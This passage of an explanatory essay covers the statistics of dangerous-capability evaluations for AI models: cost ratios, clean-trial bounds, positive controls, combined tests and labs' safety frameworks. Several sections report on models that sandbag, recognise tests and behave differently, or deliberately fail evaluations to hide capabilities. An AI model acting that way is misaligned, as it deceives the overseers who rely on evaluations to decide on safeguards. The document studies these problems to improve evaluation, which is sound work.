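Disagreements about L are often about a package of safeguards, and each part has its own L. Suppose the $10 million package in the example has two parts. A narrow filter costs $1 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. A broad block on biology costs another $9 million and prevents another $20 million. The whole package has an L of 11, which at 1% prevalence is enough to justify putting it on flagged models. But the filter has an L of 99, and the block has an L of only 1.2. Flagged models should therefore get the filter but not the block.

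Someone else might think the expected harm is ten times as large. For that person, L is 999 for the filter and about 21 for the block. Both people agree that flagged models need the filter, but they disagree about whether flagged models need the block and whether cleared models need the filter. The second disagreement is about a safeguard that costs only $1 million.

Reducing a safeguard's cost also raises its L. The share of traffic that classifiers flag fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. If their total cost fell by the same factor, their L would rise almost eightfold. Developers should then put classifiers on more models, including some that the evaluation clears, which would lead to more false alarms but make each one less harmful.

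Developers already vary their safeguards by model and task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may hand requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to an older model, but they still help users find and fix weaknesses in source code. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Fallbacks disrupt users less than refusals do, since the user still gets an answer.

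Developers can also vary safeguards by user. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive versions of some models, and OpenAI has announced plans for vetted institutions. Leong reports that Anthropic has also limited suspicious accounts to older, weaker models instead of always banning them. If vetting works, it removes much of the burden on researchers while keeping most of the protection. But it may do little for students, small laboratories and others who can't easily prove who they are. Confirming that someone belongs to a research institute, as the user who asked about chikungunya did, also doesn't establish what they intend.

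## What a clean result shows, and how to measure missed detections

A developer who leaves a cleared model without safeguards relies on the evaluation to catch dangerous models. In the invented example, it catches 90% of them. Real developers don't know what share their own evaluations catch, and even hundreds of clean results on a new model may be weak evidence that it is harmless. How weak depends on the kind of rarity involved.

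A capability has low prevalence if few models have it. A behaviour can also be rare within a single model, and its per-trial rate is the share of attempts in which that model shows it. A model that writes a working attack program in 1 of every 1,000 attempts has a per-trial rate of 0.1%. Running thousands more trials on that model would give a better estimate of its per-trial rate, but no information about prevalence.

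A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because attackers can try many times. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can run 1,000 programs and keep the one that works, but a novice with 1,000 laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, would not know which to follow.

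The per-trial rate also determines sensitivity. If a developer flags any model that succeeds at least once in n trials, the chance of catching a model with a per-trial rate of p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in all n trials. Its per-trial rate could be zero or merely low. To find how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

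(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−np), so p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Rounding this to 3/n gives the rule of three. After 520 clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58%. The exact solution to the equation is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

This 95% upper bound means that a model with a rate of 0.57% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing 520 clean results. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. Working out that chance would require a prior. The bound also may not be very reassuring. If the rate were 0.57%, an attacker who made 520 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

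### How far a clean result moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies Bayes' rule to this problem. The preprint comes from the research arm of a security company and deals with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful output at a rate of p, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe model passes every trial divided by the chance that the acceptable one does:

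likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table applies this to 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited adversarial set. The last column shows how many clean trials a developer would need if L is 100 and the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand.

| Unsafe model's per-trial rate | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Clean trials needed |
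|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 92,097 |

At a rate of 1%, a clean result is strong evidence, lowering the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. At 0.1%, the probability falls only to about 44%, and at 0.01% it barely changes. As the rate falls, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 because harmful output becomes so unlikely from either model that both usually pass. At 0.1%, the expected number of harmful outputs in 520 trials is 0.52 for the unsafe model and 0.26 for the acceptable one.

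A single harmful output can be evidence of safety. If the unsafe model's rate is 1%, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, while the acceptable model should produce two or three, so a single one fits the acceptable model better. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1%, a single harmful output favours the unsafe model with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

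Under the rule for choosing a cutoff, a developer with even prior odds and an L of 100 can clear a model only if the likelihood ratio is 1/100 or less. The last column gives the sample sizes needed to reach that ratio. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for a rate of 1% but too few for 0.1% or 0.01%.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior. If the prior odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 99 instead of even, a likelihood ratio of 0.99 is enough, and at a rate of 0.1% the developer needs 21 clean trials instead of 9,204. Two developers with the same L could disagree more than 400-fold about how much testing is enough. Any claim that a sample is big enough needs to include the prior it depends on.

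A clean result is also very hard to get in a sample this large. Over 9,204 trials, an acceptable model with a rate of 0.05% would produce harmful output between four and five times on average, and would pass every trial only about 1% of the time. A developer who insisted on a clean result would reject nearly every model that met its own standard, unless the models were much safer than the standard required. The developer could instead allow some failures and count them, but that takes more trials. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a rate of 1% and one with a rate of 0.5%.

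Much of this depends on comparing a rate with half that rate. If the alternative to a 0.1% rate is a model that never gives harmful output, the likelihood ratio of 520 clean trials is 0.59 instead of 0.77, and about half as many trials are needed. The harmless model would also always pass. For a dangerous capability, this comparison is sometimes more natural, since some models can't do the task at all.

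### Similar prompts and skilled testers

The formula treats every prompt as an independent trial, but a set of 520 prompts may contain many rewordings of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but some adjustment for similar prompts is necessary.

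Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Each prompt had five sampled responses, or 1,640 in total, but the card didn't give the number of bad ones. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to a bad response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not how often a user would receive one.

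Kaur argues that improving trials is more efficient than adding more of them. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign by a team of skilled testers who change their approach as they learn would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 0.11. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts to get evidence that strong.

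The comparison is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because the campaign is a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The 10/90 is calculated the same way as the 10/95 for a cleared model in the example of 2,000 models. Kaur invented the success rates to show how the formula works, so they aren't evidence that any real campaign is this good. The example does show why a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough. If the testers succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 10/15, or 0.67, which is weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

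A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send, because each prompt depends on what happened before. To get a second trial, the developer needs a different team or a fresh start with no shared notes. Even then, two teams with the same training may miss the same weakness, so their results would not be independent.

All of these results depend on assumed harm rates, and Kaur concedes that published estimates of those rates are sparse. The results also depend on the scoring rule staying fixed. A stricter rule that counts partly harmful answers would raise the measured rate and reduce the number of trials needed, but it would measure something less serious.

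The assumption most likely to fail is that the test resembles what attackers will do. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were much more like one another than like the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with. Without some reason to think the test prompts are representative, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often the model will cause harm after release.

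A clean result in a test of this kind may also mean only that the model refused. Kaur separates the harm rate from whether a model could produce the harmful output under any elicitation method. For rare outputs, a clean result is almost as likely if the model could produce the output as if it could not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however many prompts the testers use.

### Testing for absence

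A developer who says that a model can't do something usually means that the model does it less often than some rate that would matter. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this claim into a statistical test. The developer names a threshold rate, then runs independent trials and concludes that the capability is absent only if the results would be unlikely if the true rate were at or above the threshold.

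With a threshold of 0.1% and the usual 5% risk of error, the developer needs 2,995 trials without a success. If one success is allowed, the number rises to about 4,740. Running only 300 clean trials rules out only rates above about 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their claims that a capability was absent, given the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

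Their sequential test can reduce the number of trials. After each trial, the developer recalculates a likelihood ratio that compares the threshold rate with a lower, acceptable rate. If those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a success doubles the ratio and a failure multiplies it by about 0.9995. The developer stops when the ratio is low enough to conclude that the capability is absent or high enough to conclude that it is present. The stopping limits account for the repeated checking. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping as soon as it gives the desired answer would produce more errors than the test was designed to allow.

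The average saving is up to 40% of trials when the capability is absent. This would be valuable if each trial took an expert several hours. It wouldn't solve the problem of very rare behaviour, since a 40% cut in Kaur's largest figure would still leave more than 55,000 trials.

### Models whose status is known

Clean trials on a new model can't reveal the evaluation's sensitivity, because nobody knows whether the model has the capability. To measure sensitivity, evaluators need positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. They run the whole evaluation on each one and count how many it flags. Running it on models known to lack the capability gives the specificity. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their evaluations catch them.

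The reasoning behind the rule of three applies here too. If an evaluation flags all ten of a developer's positive controls, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The developer would need 59 positive controls, all of them flagged, to show that sensitivity is at least 95%. Running the evaluation 59 times on one model would show only how reliably it flags that model.

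Medical researchers use this design when a disease is too rare to find enough cases by testing everyone. When Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues studied hearing tests for new schoolchildren, they had to recruit children with known hearing loss separately from children without it (*Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, 2016). They knew that medical researchers generally advise against this design for a main study.

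The people whose status is easiest to establish are usually also the easiest to diagnose. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the comparison group the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The paper cites a review of 184 studies in which designs of this kind overestimated a test's performance about threefold, compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

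In the two-distribution example, the evaluation has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84% with a cutoff of 1. Suppose the developer's positive controls are unusually strong and average 3 instead of 2, while its harmless models are unusually weak and average −1 instead of 0. Both measured figures then rise to 98%. If the developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model has the capability, it will think a clear result lowers that chance to 2%, when it actually lowers it to 16%.

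The remedy is to include hard cases, meaning positive controls just above the capability threshold and harmless models just below it. The status of these models is the hardest to establish, so they take a lot of work to prepare. A developer with only a few hard cases should at least report their results separately from those for easy cases. Staff who grade the results shouldn't know which models are controls.

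A developer can also make an evaluation look better than it is by leaving out runs with no clear outcome. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear result as an error, whichever group the patient belongs to. The same rule would suit AI evaluations in which the software crashes or a grader can't decide. If a positive control's run ends that way, the developer should count it as a missed detection.

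### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators who do it badly will miss capabilities that a more determined user could find. This lowers sensitivity, as weaker prompting did in the two-distribution example. Barnett and Thiergart correctly argue that evaluators can never be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do, so no evaluation can completely rule out a capability.

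A developer needs to know how often its own procedure finds a capability that is there, not to prove that no possible method could reveal a dangerous capability. Positive controls can give a rough estimate of this rate if their ability is about as hard to draw out as that of the model under test.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built models of this kind. Some sandbagged, meaning they could do a task well but hid this on tests, while others were harmless decoys. A separate team had to work out which were which. The team's methods mostly worked in a practice round with simple models. With five harder models, the team classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbagging, which suggests that the practice round would have been a misleading measure of accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that ten models are too few to estimate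 error rates.

The most useful finding was that a small amount of extra training on the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less for a capability evaluation, because the developer mainly needs to know how well the model can perform, not why it did worse before. The researchers had deliberately trained these models to underperform, and they warn that models that underperform for other reasons might be harder to restore to full performance.

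### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could, in principle, behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured only whether models can tell the two apart. Twelve models were asked whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

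These figures are for transcripts that the models read after the fact, in answer to a direct question. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether models think about being tested while they work, or whether they act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports some evidence on this from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert behaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, it decreased, so awareness of a test changed the result. But the experiment was about how the model chose to behave, and a model that behaves better when watched doesn't necessarily hide what it can do.

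If models did hide dangerous capabilities, positive controls could give false reassurance. Kaur points out that an evaluation may easily catch a control that shows its capability openly and still miss a new model that hides it. Suppose the evaluation catches 90% of positive controls, but a third of the new models that have the capability recognise the test and deliberately fail it. Sensitivity for new models is then 60%. If the prior is 50%, the chance that a cleared model has the capability is about 30%, but a developer using the 90% figure would calculate 9.5%. The one-third is invented, and no one appears to have measured the real share.

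### Reviewers who rarely find anything

People may also have to search an evaluation's results for the few runs in which a model did something dangerous. Psychologists have studied similar searches for two decades. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

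Low prevalence can therefore reduce the sensitivity of human reviewers as well as the PPV. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts show a dangerous success, a reviewer whose miss rate rises from 7% to 30% overlooks 30 of them instead of 7. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to this effect, but nobody seems to have tested whether it is this large for people reading AI transcripts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

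Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review failed attempts to make people search more carefully, including forcing them to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. They had more success by mixing extra images with known targets into the task and telling people afterwards where the target had been. This increased the share of real targets that people found, with very few false alarms. When people had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the extra images.

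Evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses but raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people check each image.

An evaluator could measure how many dangerous successes reviewers miss by mixing transcripts known to contain one into each batch, even if this didn't make the reviewers more alert. The inserted transcripts would need to be as varied and as hard to spot as real ones. Otherwise, reviewers would appear to miss fewer successes than they do, just as easy positive controls make an evaluation look more sensitive than it is.

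### Noticing that a model has crossed the threshold

Developers test a succession of models, so a later evaluation may catch a dangerous capability that an earlier one missed. The harm from the missed detection then depends on how long that takes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that developers can't run evaluations constantly, and that models must not accidentally reach a capability threshold without stronger safeguards.

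*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this process. In the model, danger runs on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the capability threshold at 5, and AI systems' true level of danger rises as they improve. Evaluators have tests for different levels, and their estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The estimate can be too low but never too high.

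Each level has a detection rate, which reflects how thoroughly the evaluators test there. R is the sum of these rates over all the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. The chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is exp(−R).

In one example, evaluators test equally thoroughly at every level, and a detection rate of 0.5 per level reproduces the published results. By the time systems reach level 10, R is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the chance that the evaluators have missed the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. When they do notice it, systems have risen another 1.5 levels on average. This delay is 1.5 time steps if danger rises by one level per step.

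Then Bova and colleagues suppose that the evaluators run out of resources to build harder tests, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. R is now 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40%. Evaluators who started with four times the detection rate would almost never miss the crossing if they kept that rate up, but they would miss it about 10% of the time if their rate also dropped to 0.1 above level 6.

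The average delay in the first case falls from 1.5 to 1.27, even though testing has got worse. That average includes only the crossings that the evaluators eventually notice, and with so little testing above level 6, they notice most of those early. A developer that judged its evaluations by how quickly they caught past crossings could therefore conclude that they were improving when they were missing far more crossings.

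Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between harder tests and tests near the current estimated level of danger. They warn that if evaluators tested only just above the threshold, they would have little idea how fast danger was rising and might be unprepared when a system did cross, even though tests below the threshold can't detect a crossing.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't account for the fact that real capabilities don't lie on a single scale. It also leaves out false alarms, which real evaluations do produce and which staff can use as an excuse to dismiss a correct warning. Bova and colleagues checked whether published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR could supply real detection rates. They decided against a full case study because those evaluations report how often a model succeeded at various tasks, and it is hard to infer from that how likely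 the tests were to catch a dangerous model.

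## Combining tests and testing in stages

Developers usually run several dangerous capability evaluations on a model, and the results can disagree. With two evaluations, a developer can flag a model only when both are positive or when at least one is. Requiring both produces fewer false alarms but misses dangerous models more often than accepting either one.

In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 models have the capability. The first evaluation, a cheap set of questions, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The second, which experts grade, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Suppose the two are independent, so that among models with the capability, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other, and the same is true among models without it.

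Multiplying the two evaluations' rates then gives the rates at which they agree. Both flag 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the capable models and 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4% of the others. Both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the capable models and clear 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of the others.

| Flag a model if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed detections | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first flags it | 95% | 80% | 50 | 19,800 | 4.6% |
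| the second flags it | 90% | 98% | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| both flag it | 85.5% | 99.6% | 145 | 396 | 68% |
| either flags it | 99.5% | 78.4% | 5 | 21,384 | 4.4% |

In the odds form, the likelihood ratios of independent results are multiplied together. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 on the first evaluation and 45 on the second, so flags on both have a combined ratio of about 214. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the posterior odds are about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of about 68%.

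The rules differ only in how they treat models on which the evaluations disagree, and the best rule depends on the cost ratio, L. The second evaluation flags 45 capable models and 1,584 harmless ones that the first does not, or about 35 harmless for each capable one. The first flags 95 capable models and 19,404 harmless ones that the second does not, or about 204 for each. A developer should therefore require both flags if L is below 35 and accept either if L is above 204. In between, it should follow the second evaluation and ignore the first. Adding a test can make decisions worse if the developer combines the results with the wrong rule.

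A developer that requires both flags can test in parallel, running both evaluations on every model, or in series, running the second only on models that the first one flags. The final result is the same. If the cheaper evaluation goes first, experts have to grade only the 20,750 models it flags. Starting with the expert evaluation would leave only 2,880 models for the cheaper one, but experts would have to grade all 100,000. The cheaper evaluation usually goes first for this reason.

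The choice of rule also depends on how the tested skills relate to the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says a model has High cyber capability if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. Either skill is enough, so a developer with one test for each should flag a model that tests positive on either. If an attack requires several skills together, a model that clearly lacks one can't carry it out alone, so a single failed test may be enough to clear it.

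### When tests make the same mistakes

Real AI evaluations are rarely independent, because they often share prompts, software tools and graders. If the shared tools work badly, a capable model may fail two tests for the same reason. A lenient grader may accept plausible but wrong answers on both. Strong models that fall just short of the capability threshold are also more likely than weak ones to set off false alarms on every test.

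Suppose that in the example the first evaluation flags half of the harmless models that the second flags, instead of a fifth, and misses a quarter of the capable models that the second misses, instead of a twentieth. Requiring both evaluations to flag a model then produces 990 false alarms instead of 396 and lowers the PPV from 68% to 47%. Accepting a flag from either evaluation misses 25 capable models instead of 5.

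Each rule therefore prevents fewer of the errors the developer chose it to prevent than the multiplication implies, but slightly more of the other kind. Requiring both flags catches 875 capable models instead of 855, and accepting either flag produces 20,790 false alarms instead of 21,384.

However often the errors coincide, requiring both flags can't produce more false alarms than the 1,980 from the second evaluation alone, and accepting either flag can't miss more capable models than the 50 that the first evaluation misses alone. A developer who knows only that the errors tend to coincide can report a PPV of between about 30% and 69% for the stricter rule. To narrow the range, the developer could run both evaluations on models already known to have or lack the capability and measure the combination's error rates directly. Using different graders and tools for the second evaluation would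 also make the errors less likely to coincide.

More tests of the same kind offer little protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, because it could fail all of them. OpenAI's framework proposes either a method that gets the model to show its real ability or "a conservative upper bound" on what it would have scored if it had tried.

### False alarms over many tests and versions

If a developer counts a flag from any single test as a positive result, adding tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a harmless model takes 20 independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 2%. The chance that it passes all of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. If the developer tests five harmless versions of the model this way, and all 100 results are independent, the chance rises to 87%.

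The real figure is probably lower because versions of a model resemble one another and usually take the same tests, so the same false alarm may recur. If all the errors coincided, the chance would stay at 2%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate to at most 2% with 20 tests, the developer sets each test's cutoff to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This works however the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false alarm rates.

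Lowering each test's false alarm rate increases missed detections. In the two-distribution example, where harmless models average 0 and capable ones average 2, reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% moves the cutoff from 2.05 to 3.09 and lowers sensitivity from 48% to 14%. The loss matters less if many tests can reveal the same capability. If all 20 could do so independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would still be about 95%. But if the 20 tests cover 20 different dangers, only one test can detect each capability.

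The correction also doesn't depend on prevalence or on how harmful each kind of error is. At a prevalence of 1%, the best cutoff is 2.05 for a developer whose L is 12 and 3.09 for one whose L is 1.5. A developer who applies the correction out of habit, raising the cutoff from 2.05 to 3.09, therefore cuts the weight on missed detections to an eighth with no new information about how bad they are.

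A follow-up test is often a better way to control false alarms. Suppose the developer keeps the original cutoffs and gives every flagged model an independent second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Each of the 20 tests then has a 0.04% chance of producing a confirmed false alarm, and the chance across all 20 is about 0.8%. Sensitivity for a capability that only one test can detect is 0.48 × 0.90, or 43%, compared with 14% under the correction. The follow-up tests cost more, but a harmless model needs only 0.4 of them on average.

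Repeated testing can also lead to missed detections. Suppose a developer makes five versions of a dangerous model and releases the first one that passes its evaluation. If the evaluation has a sensitivity of 90% and its errors are independent, at least one version has a 41% chance of passing. A flag on an earlier version should count as evidence against later ones unless the developer has reduced the capability in between.

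### Why the first stage needs a lower cutoff

In serial testing, only the models that the first stage flags go on to the second. The second stage can therefore correct the first stage's false alarms but not its missed detections, and it adds missed detections of its own. If three stages each catch 95% of capable models and their errors are independent, the full sequence catches only about 86%.

A first-stage false alarm is also cheaper, because it leads to another test and only occasionally to unnecessary safeguards. In the earlier invented example, the developer's safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $120 million of expected harm, so L is 11. The developer could add a second evaluation that costs $100,000 and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. A false alarm at the first stage would then cost $100,000 plus a 2% chance of spending $10 million on unnecessary safeguards, or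 $300,000 on average. A missed detection at that stage would forfeit a 90% chance of a $110 million net benefit, worth $98.9 million after subtracting the cost of the second test. L for the first stage would therefore be about 330.

At a prevalence of 1%, adding a second stage lowers the best first-stage cutoff in the two-distribution example from 2.10 to 0.40. The first stage then catches 95% of capable models instead of 46%, but it also flags 35% of harmless ones. The two stages together catch 85% of capable models and raise false alarms for 0.7% of harmless ones, compared with 1.8% for a single stage.

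The developer must also decide what to do with a flagged model while waiting for the next result. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached Critical cyber capability, the level above High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some work on the model, and that many Astra projects stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further evaluations. A false alarm would have delayed those projects by a few weeks, but waiting for confirmation before acting would have left a dangerous model less protected during that time.

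### Training computation as a first filter

Some laws use training computation as the first stage because it identifies a small group of models without testing any of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations pose systemic risk, and it then requires their developers to evaluate them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher.

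The filter spares the developers of thousands of small models from testing and the false alarms it would produce. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have the capability, and 1,000 models exceed the compute threshold, including 80 of the capable ones. Prevalence is then 0.1% among all models and 8% among those above the threshold. With the filter, an evaluation with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% gives 72 correct flags and 46 false alarms, for a PPV of 61%. Without the filter, it would give 90 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms, for a PPV of 1.8%. The filter avoids 4,949 false alarms but misses 18 more dangerous models, or one for every 275 false alarms avoided. Counting only these errors, the filter is worthwhile if L is below 275. Because it also reduces the number of tests, it is attractive at somewhat higher values too.

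Training computation is only a proxy for capability, so the filter makes both kinds of error. It wrongly flags the video generators on Epoch AI's list, for example. It could also miss a small model trained on biological data that is dangerous but falls well below the threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve models without major new training runs. As that becomes more common, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable general-purpose models.

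The EU's law allows both kinds of error to be corrected. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer has an incentive to report a false alarm, but no one has a similar incentive to report a missed detection. Until the Commission notices a wrongly cleared model, the systemic-risk rules don't require its developer to evaluate it.

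### Automated tests followed by experts

Under its framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests, called "Scalable Evaluations", because it now releases models too often for experts to examine every one in depth. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can decide that the model has reached the capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, outside evaluators or laboratory studies such as uplift trials. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

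OpenAI tries to avoid missed detections at the automated stage by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, with the most capable settings and the best available software tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

The framework says these tests should have "high precision and high recall" (high PPV and sensitivity), but its section on measurement sets no target for either. No test can guarantee high precision by itself, because precision also depends on prevalence.

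The deep dives are meant to check the automated results. To find missed detections, the committee needs to order some deep dives for models that the automated tests cleared. The framework allows this but doesn't require it, and the committee may recommend no further action when a model scores below every indicative threshold.

A wrongly cleared model can then go on sale without the safeguards that a High rating requires. The error can also affect models derived from it. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capability has increased significantly. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless testing if the original decision was right, but if it was wrong, the derived models may have the same capability and also lack the safeguards.

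This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. No replacement appears to have come out by early October.

### Cutoffs below the capability threshold

Google DeepMind deliberately sets some of its cutoffs low. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and places an "alert threshold" slightly below each one. A model that reaches an alert threshold may not have the critical capability yet, but the alert means it could reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

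The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover both progress between assessments and measurement error. Suppose a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the company runs a full assessment every six months. Scores would then rise 12 points between assessments. If a score can also understate a model's ability by 5 points, the alert threshold should be 80 − 12 − 5 = 63. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the company can lower the threshold to 51 or run full assessments every three months. Google DeepMind says it may make either change when the gap looks too small.

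This design reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. In the example, the company's models take eight and a half months to go from a score of 63 to a score of 80, and any model it tests in that time sets off an alert without having reached the critical level. This seems to have happened with real models. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by the regulatory analysis site ConductAtlas, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but not the critical level. If Google's assessment is right, both alerts were false alarms about the models' capability at the time, though they may still have been good warnings about later models.

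An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the developer concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when new evidence shows that the old threshold was too low. But a developer can also convince itself to move the threshold because an alert is inconvenient, so it should record its reason and test the new threshold on earlier models.

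Google DeepMind uses a lighter first stage for new versions of a model it has already assessed. It looks at the version's size, origin and general benchmark scores to decide whether another full assessment is needed, and may also run automated forms of its dangerous capability tests. This saves work when little has changed, but a version that has gained a narrow skill in virology might show no improvement on general benchmarks.

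Under the framework, a model that reaches none of its levels is an acceptable risk for deployment, so a wrongly cleared model needs no extra safeguards. Google DeepMind may still discover the mistake by monitoring use after release. Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels", which cover less severe harm and call for proportionate safeguards. If the company wrongly places a model below the critical level for biological weapons, the model may still reach the tracked level and get some safeguards. There is no tracked level for cyber attacks, so a model wrongly placed below the critical level there would not get these safeguards.

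### Clearing models that are far behind

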